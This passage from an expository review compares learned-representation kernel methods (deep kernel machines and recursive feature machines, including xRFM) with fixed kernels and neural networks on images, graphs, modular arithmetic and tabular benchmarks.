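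The two kernel methods differ in much more than whether the kernel is learned. The fixed kernel came from a ten-layer design without skip connections, while the deep kernel machine was based on a ResNet. The fixed kernel was fitted to the labels by least squares, using a million altered images. The deep kernel machine was trained with Adam to maximise the probability of the correct class, using freshly altered images in every epoch. The choice of loss alone can affect accuracy substantially. When Milsom and colleagues switched their 2023 model from a classification loss to a Gaussian one, which is close to least squares, accuracy fell from 87.9 to 86.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 64.1 to 26.9 per cent on CIFAR-100.

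More than half of the 3.3-point lead over the fixed kernel came from random draws and longer training, introduced between 2023 and 2024 in a deep kernel machine that could already learn its Gram matrices. But approximation put the deep kernel machine at a disadvantage, since it relied on at most 2,048 inducing points per layer while the fixed kernel used its training images exactly. The benefit of learning could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points. A fixed kernel with the ResNet layout, the same loss and no inducing points would give a much better estimate.

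In the convolutional version of the deep kernel machine, an ordinary convolution compares images with inducing points, using the mixing weights as its filters. This complicates the claim that the method contains no neural network. Milsom and colleagues describe deep kernel machines as having neither weights nor features, which is accurate for the fully connected version. A convolutional layer with 3 × 3 patches, 2,048 inducing points and the same number in the layer below has about 37.7 million mixing weights, compared with about 4.2 million entries in its learned Gram matrix.

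Unlike a network's weights, the mixing weights cannot change the kernel between two images if G_ii stays equal to K_ii. They can only change how well the inducing points approximate it. When G_ii can differ from K_ii, the weights help determine which image patterns the learned changes apply to, so they are part of how the model learns its representation. Training the Gram matrices with the mixing weights frozen at random values would show how much each contributes.

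The image results are good evidence that a method outside the usual family of neural networks can match a reasonably well-trained network if it learns its representation. They are weaker evidence that learning the representation is the whole difference between networks and fixed kernels. The main comparisons are also limited to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs. Milsom and colleagues did not try ImageNet because their implementation was too inefficient for large images.

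### Tasks where the fixed kernel was enough

Anson, Milsom and Aitchison (2024), in *Flexible infinite-width graph convolutional networks and the importance of representation learning*, applied deep kernel machines to graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. A graph convolutional network updates each node by averaging over its neighbours and applying learned weights. Anson and colleagues built a deep kernel machine with the same averaging step and compared it with the fixed NNGP kernel and a standard network.

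Some of the tasks were to label the nodes of a single graph, such as a graph of scientific papers linked by citations. The homophily ratio measures how often linked nodes share a label. The table shows test accuracy on six of the nine node datasets.

| Dataset | Homophily ratio | Fixed kernel | Deep kernel machine | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire (words in an article) | 0.05 | 67.1% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
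| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 0.22 | 27.0% | 57.7% | 58.5% |
| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 0.24 | 39.1% | 70.8% | 67.8% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 0.74 | 70.9% | 69.5% | 70.3% |
| Pubmed (papers) | 0.80 | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.0% |
| Cora (papers) | 0.81 | 82.8% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

On the three citation graphs, learning the kernel brought no benefit, and the fixed kernel slightly outperformed both other methods. When Anson and colleagues varied ν, a strong pull towards the fixed kernel worked better on these datasets. A plausible reason is that papers mostly cite others on the same topic, so averaging over neighbours already places papers with the same label close together. Ghorbani and colleagues' theory of fixed kernels similarly predicts that a network has little left to learn about the representation if the inputs already vary mainly in the directions that matter.

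That averaging can mislead where neighbours tend to have different labels, and there the learned kernel was far ahead. Across the nine datasets, lower homophily went with a larger gain from learning, though with so few datasets the evidence is only moderately convincing (p = 0.04). On the Roman Empire dataset, the network clearly outperformed the deep kernel machine, but it used dropout, for which the deep kernel machine had no equivalent. Without dropout, the network's validation accuracy fell from 83.3 to 77.0 per cent.

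The other tasks were to classify whole molecules. The deep kernel machine beat the fixed kernel on all six datasets, by 4 to 41 percentage points. The largest gap was on a set of 600 enzymes in six classes, where the fixed kernel got 31.6 per cent right, the deep kernel machine 72.4 and a published network 75.2.

Some of the fixed kernel's scores, like its 72 per cent on MNIST, are low enough to suggest that it may have been a weak baseline. Anson and colleagues' tables omit the specialised fixed kernels that researchers have designed for graphs since at least 2003, so the gains on molecules and on graphs such as Squirrel may overstate how much a learned kernel improves on the best fixed one. This objection applies less to the citation graphs, where the fixed kernel matched the network. The same three researchers ran both the image and the graph experiments, so replications by other groups,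 with stronger fixed kernels, would make the evidence more secure.

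## Recursive feature machines, 2022 to 2026

Deep kernel machines learn a Gram matrix at each of many layers, whereas a recursive feature machine (RFM) learns a single matrix M and has no layers. M sets how much a difference in each direction adds to the distance between two inputs, and an ordinary kernel then uses that distance. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin first circulated the method in 2022 and published it in *Science* in 2024. Wherever an RFM matches a deep network, one learned linear map was enough, so the method helps test the claim that learned representations need depth.

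### Learning a distance from gradients

The method starts with M equal to the identity matrix, which gives the usual distance, and then repeats two steps.

1. Fit kernel ridge regression, using (x − x')ᵀM(x − x') inside the kernel in place of ‖x − x'‖².
2. Take the gradient of the fitted predictor f at every training example, and set M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

The new M is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). Its diagonal entries measure how strongly the prediction changes with each input coordinate, and the other entries show which coordinates act together. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) give ten rounds as the usual maximum in *xRFM* and keep the round with the lowest validation error. Some versions take the square root of M before using it.

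Suppose the first fit is f(x) = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. Its gradient is (0.9, 0.1) at every example, so

M = [[0.81, 0.09], [0.09, 0.01]].

A unit move along x₁ now adds 0.81 to the squared distance, 81 times as much as the 0.01 added by a unit move along x₂. A move of (1, −9) leaves the prediction unchanged and adds nothing to the distance.

M can therefore adapt to a label that depends only on x₁ − x₂, which separate length-scales for each coordinate cannot. The gradient of a good fit is then proportional to (1, −1), so a move of (t, t) has zero length under M.

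In the same example, if the label depends on x₁ alone, the small error in the first fit becomes permanent, because the next kernel can respond only to 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂. In practice, M rarely ignores a direction completely, because a curved predictor has different gradients at different examples. Some versions also add a small multiple of the identity to M as a safeguard, but errors in one round still affect the next.

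The labels affect M through the coefficients of the fitted predictor, so an RFM learns a representation. M also has many more entries than a kernel usually has hyperparameters. With d input coordinates, it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 210 for a table with 20 columns. Each round computes all of them from one kernel fit, so no search is needed.

### Do networks learn the same matrix?

A network layer also changes distances when it multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The squared distance between two inputs h and h' becomes (h − h')ᵀWᵀW(h − h'), so WᵀW has the same role as M. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that in a trained network, WᵀW is proportional to some power of the AGOP, where the gradients are taken with respect to that layer's input. They called this the Neural Feature Ansatz and found that it held well in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and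 transformers. If the ansatz is right, RFMs copy the main thing each layer of a network learns.

Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, object that the ansatz is an educated guess with no derivation behind it. They offer a formula that must hold whenever training with weight decay λ reaches a stationary point:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ. The proof is short. At a stationary point, λW + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢhᵢᵀ = 0, where δᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ turns δᵢ into gᵢ and gives the formula.

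In five-layer networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the final weights better than the AGOP did. It also has no exponent to choose, whereas the ansatz works for a linear network with L layers only if the exponent is 1/L.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the ansatz fails badly. The target is 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are exactly (1, 1, 0, 0). At that point the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP is concentrated on the first two coordinates. But the network needs its largest weights for x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times as large. After training, the cosine similarity with WᵀW was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

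Few real datasets are so lopsided. The theorem holds at every stationary point, including those of networks that predict badly, so it does not explain why training finds useful features. The formula also matches the weights poorly for most of training, before the network fits its data.

In practice the two matrices work about equally well. Boix-Adsera and colleagues ran the RFM loop with each of them on 120 small datasets from the UCI repository. Average accuracy was 83.7 per cent for a fixed Laplacian kernel, 85.1 for the usual RFM and 85.2 for the version based on the theorem. For kernels that depend only on inner products, they showed that both matrices are sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples, with slightly different weights.

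The comparison with the fixed kernel is also a fairly clean test of whether learned features help, because both methods use the same type of kernel. The gain from learning features was about 1.4 points.

### What a poor fit can reveal

Every RFM begins with a fixed-kernel fit, and the number of examples a fixed kernel needs grows quickly with the degree of the target. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, proved that the gradients of a fit can reveal the important directions with far fewer examples than accurate predictions require.

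The inputs are random corners of a d-dimensional cube, and the target is a polynomial in a few unknown directions, each a linear combination of the coordinates. With between dᵖ and dᵖ⁺¹ examples, kernel ridge regression learns only the parts of the target up to degree p. If those parts involve all the unknown directions, the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP recover them as d grows. The proof also requires that the directions not put too much weight on a few coordinates, though the experiments suggest that the method works more widely.

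One of their test targets is

z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, with z = u·x,

where u is an unknown direction in 100 dimensions. The linear and fourth-degree parts contribute about equally to its variance. Learning the fourth-degree part with a fixed kernel takes on the order of 100⁴, or 100 million, examples. The linear part already points along u, and in this theory it takes only somewhat more than 100 examples to learn. A fit to 1,000 examples could therefore miss half the variance and still identify u quite well.

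Using this M in the next fit stretches the inputs along the relevant directions relative to the others. Ghorbani and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed kernel works well on inputs stretched this way. Zhu and colleagues proved that the stretching happens but only conjectured how much it improves the second fit. In their simulations, further rounds substantially reduced both the test error and the error in the estimated directions.

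The effect of repeated rounds is easiest to follow when the predictor is linear. Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, studied this case with several outputs and uncorrelated inputs. With unlimited data, each direction evolves separately. If its true strength is m and the current estimate is f, the next estimate is

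m·s/(s + λ), with s = √(f² + ε),

where λ is the ridge penalty and ε is a small constant. Take λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001. A direction of strength 1 starts at 0.91 and settles at 0.90. A direction of strength 0.05 starts at 0.045, falls to 0.016 after one more round, and ends near 0.005. Ordinary ridge regression would have shrunk both by the same factor and stopped there. The RFM keeps the strong direction and nearly removes the weak one, which is useful if the weak one is noise.

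Cheng and colleagues showed that this procedure is a version of iteratively reweighted least squares, an older technique for finding predictors that use few directions. They also proved that with n examples, the learned matrix in every round differs from its value under unlimited data by at most order √(d/n). The error does not build up across rounds, even though they all reuse the same data.

Some targets, such as the product of four coordinates (a sparse parity), have no low-degree parts to help with learning. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained RFMs on sparse parities with 50 input coordinates and found that 50,000 examples were enough to identify the four relevant ones. With that much data, a fixed kernel that treats all coordinates alike could capture at most about 22 per cent of such a target, averaged over the possible choices of four.

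### Modular arithmetic

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and taking the remainder after dividing by p. The usual encoding represents each number as a list of p entries, all 0 except for a single 1. With p = 61, there are 3,721 possible pairs, and a typical experiment trains on half of them.

A fixed Gaussian kernel cannot solve this task. On this encoding, its value depends only on whether two pairs have the same first number or the same second number. Two different pairs that match in one position never have the same sum, so the training examples most similar to a test pair all have the wrong label.

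Networks grok this task, reaching nearly perfect accuracy on new pairs only long after they have fitted the training pairs. Mallinar and colleagues found that RFMs do the same, so late generalisation requires neither a neural network nor gradient descent. Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin repeated the result in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), reaching 100 per cent test accuracy with p = 61.

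The structure of the learned M explains how the kernel generalises. M develops square blocks whose entries are constant along each diagonal, with the diagonals wrapping round at the edges. In a block that compares the first numbers of two inputs, similarity depends only on how far apart those numbers are on a clock face with p hours, whereas the fixed kernel treats any two different numbers as equally unlike. M acquires this block structure gradually over the rounds, while the training accuracy is already perfect.

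Tomàs and colleagues then found training sets that stop the method from generalising. They trained on over 98 per cent of the data, leaving out only the 61 pairs in which a number is added to itself. With a Gaussian kernel, the RFM got none of the missing pairs right. When they removed one more training pair at random, its accuracy on the held-out pairs rose to 98 per cent. With a quadratic kernel, accuracy reached only 62 per cent after they removed 100 pairs, and 91 per cent after 200.

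The first training set is symmetric, since it contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b). The RFM learns this symmetry and nothing else about addition, and M has strong entries only between a number and itself or its counterpart in the other position. The method can then answer correctly for the mirror image of any training pair, but this doesn't help with a held-out pair such as (7, 7), which is its own mirror image. Removing one pair at random breaks the symmetry, while removing pairs together with their mirror images preserves it. When pairs were removed with their mirror images, accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed near zero regardless of how many were removed.

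As a check, Tomàs and colleagues started the method with an M that encoded only the swap and trained it on a random half of the pairs for p = 29. It correctly solved every test pair that was the mirror image of a training pair, and no others. The paper's title slightly overstates the finding. Symmetric data keep an RFM from generalising when it starts, as usual, from the identity matrix, but starting from an M that encoded a different symmetry gave 100 per cent accuracy on the original symmetric training set. The evidence is experimental, and there is no proof yet.

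### Wrong labels and uneven data

RFMs and networks perform about equally well on clean modular arithmetic, but Pasternak (2025), in the master's thesis *K-Inverse-RFM*, found that networks did much better on flawed data. With p = 61, Pasternak gave wrong labels to between 2 and 32 per cent of the training pairs. Networks kept their test accuracy above 80 per cent throughout, while the RFM's accuracy fell sharply and was 68 points lower than the networks' at 32 per cent noise. RFMs also did much worse than networks when some training pairs were repeated and others were missing.

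To locate the problem, Pasternak gave a fixed Laplacian kernel the first-layer features of a network trained with 16 per cent wrong labels. The kernel was then almost perfect at every noise level and beat the network, so it could handle wrong labels once it had good features.

Those features had already passed through a nonlinear function, which M cannot reproduce. This explains only part of the gap, because random linear features with the right clock-face structure also did far better than the ordinary RFM. A suitable linear map therefore existed, but the AGOP of a predictor fitted to noisy labels did not recover it, which illustrates the risk that errors in one round carry over to the next.

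Pasternak's modified version transforms the labels using the kernel matrix before each fit, averages M over several rounds and uses a larger ridge penalty (0.01 instead of 0.00001). On average it closed 64 per cent of the gap under label noise. The larger penalty may account for part of the improvement, since a tiny penalty makes a kernel follow wrong labels closely.

### One matrix for every input

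A more basic limit, even with clean labels and unlimited data, is that M is the same for every input, while different inputs may need different features. Suppose the data fall into two equal groups, and the label is x₁ in one and x₂ in the other. The gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so M = [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.5]]. This M only rescales the ordinary distance, so the method has learned nothing about which coordinate matters for which group.

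In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem. Their data come from K clusters, and in each cluster the label depends on a different direction. They gave the RFM the true AGOP of the target, which removed any error from estimating it. Even so, as K grows, the errors of both the RFM and a fixed kernel stay above a positive constant if the number of examples grows only as a fixed power of K. A network with one hidden layer can reduce the error to zero with about K⁷ examples, because each cluster can have its own hidden units.

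The network in this theorem is the best fit among all networks with weights of limited size, and the theorem does not prove that gradient descent would find it. With 50 clusters, K⁷ is about 780 billion. A second theorem shows that when training starts from very small weights, each hidden unit soon lines up with a single cluster. This theorem assumes unlimited data and covers only the early stage of training.

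The experiments provide more persuasive evidence about practical sample sizes. Abedsoltan and colleagues trained networks with 4,096 hidden units on 20,000 to 500,000 examples in 40 dimensions. With one or two clusters, the RFM did about as well as the networks and much better than a fixed Laplacian kernel. With more clusters, its lead over the fixed kernel shrank, and by 50 clusters the networks clearly outperformed both. Given enough data, the networks even beat separate fixed kernels that used the true cluster of every example.

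The hidden units had specialised as the theory predicts, while none did with random weights. In a test with 25 clusters, 16 per cent of the active rectified linear units pointed almost entirely along the directions of one cluster, and about two-thirds of those responded mainly to inputs from that cluster. With a smoother activation function, 78 per cent of the active units specialised.

Abedsoltan and colleagues also used a trained network to sort inputs into clusters, then fitted a separate RFM to each cluster. These RFMs did nearly as well as ones fitted to the true clusters. The single RFM lacked a way to treat inputs from different clusters differently.

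Images raise the same difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 image, M has 4.7 million distinct entries, but they define a single linear map of the pixels. Neither this map nor separate length-scales can detect a stroke wherever it appears.

### Tables of data

xRFM, the version that Beaglehole and colleagues built for tables, relaxes the restriction to one matrix. It fits an RFM to a sample of the data, finds the direction in which the predictions vary most, and splits the data in half at the median along that direction. It repeats this until no group has more than 60,000 examples, then trains a separate RFM on each group. In a synthetic example, one set of three inputs mattered when x₀ was positive and another set when it was not. xRFM split on x₀ and found the right three inputs on each side.

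Splitting also avoids the n × n kernel matrix, which is the usual obstacle. Training time grows roughly as n log n, and each prediction uses only one group.

Columns in a table usually have separate meanings, unlike neighbouring pixels, and xRFM uses this. It can keep only the diagonal of M, which amounts to learning one length-scale per column, and its kernel can come from a wider family. Decision trees have a similar bias because they split on one column at a time. Boosted trees, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, have long been the standard method for tables.

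The TALENT benchmark compares xRFM with 31 other methods on 300 datasets. The table covers the 100 regression datasets. The average error is relative to the spread of the labels, and lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Type | Mean rank | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| xRFM | Kernel with learned M | 4.70 | 0.311 |
| TabPFN-v2 | Pre-trained transformer | 6.55 | 0.323 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 7.79 | 0.336 |
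| RealMLP | Carefully tuned network | 8.20 | 0.329 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 10.6 | 0.355 |
| Laplacian kernel | Fixed kernel | 12.3 | 0.373 |
| MLP | Plain network | 15.2 | 0.418 |

A fixed kernel beat a plain network, so learned features alone do not give a network an advantage on tabular data. xRFM's average error was 17 per cent lower than the fixed kernel's, but not all of that comes from learning M. xRFM also did significantly better than the original RFM, which learns M too, so the wider choice of kernels and the other changes helped. The benchmark's code limited TabPFN-v2 to 10,000 training examples per dataset, which put it at some disadvantage.

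Classification results were more mixed. xRFM ranked first on two-class datasets with more than 10,000 examples. On smaller two-class datasets, TabPFN-v2 ranked first with a mean rank of 5.02, and xRFM was second with 8.75. TabPFN-v2 also led narrowly on datasets with three to ten classes, and RealMLP led on datasets with more than ten.

Results on a second benchmark, TabArena-Lite, were less favourable. It rates methods by how often they beat each other, so higher ratings are better. The ratings below are for versions that were tuned and then averaged over several settings.

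| Method | Regression (13 datasets) | Two classes | More classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1721 | 1461 | 1359 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1602 | 1398 | 1418 |
| xRFM | 1563 | 1310 | 1357 |
| CatBoost | 1558 | 1364 | 1441 |

Boosted trees beat xRFM on both kinds of classification, and LightGBM was also ahead on regression. Beaglehole and colleagues suggest that TabArena's stronger baselines and use of cross-validation may explain why the results differ between the benchmarks. The choice of datasets does not explain the difference, because xRFM still ranked first on the TALENT regression datasets that also appear in TabArena. xRFM made its regression predictions about ten times as fast as RealMLP.

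Large datasets are less of an obstacle for recursive feature machines than they once were. On 17 tabular datasets with between 70,000 and 500,000 examples, xRFM was compared with boosted trees and several neural networks, and had the best average result for regression and the second best for classification. On the wave energy dataset, its relative error was 0.0020, against 0.0024 for RealMLP and 0.0918 for XGBoost.

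On this evidence, kernels that learn a distance are among the strongest methods for regression on tabular data and competitive for classification, while fixed kernels remain a respectable baseline. TabPFN-v2, which uses a representation learned from other data, has the advantage on small classification tables. The comparisons date from 2025, so they omit newer models. Belkin, who helped invent RFMs, is also an author of the xRFM paper, so independent tests would be useful.

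xRFM is quick to try on a new table. With fewer than 3,000 examples, it ran at least 100 times as fast as the other methods except TabPFN-v2. Beaglehole and colleagues also found that results improved further when they trained xRFM, CatBoost and XGBoost and kept whichever did best on validation data.
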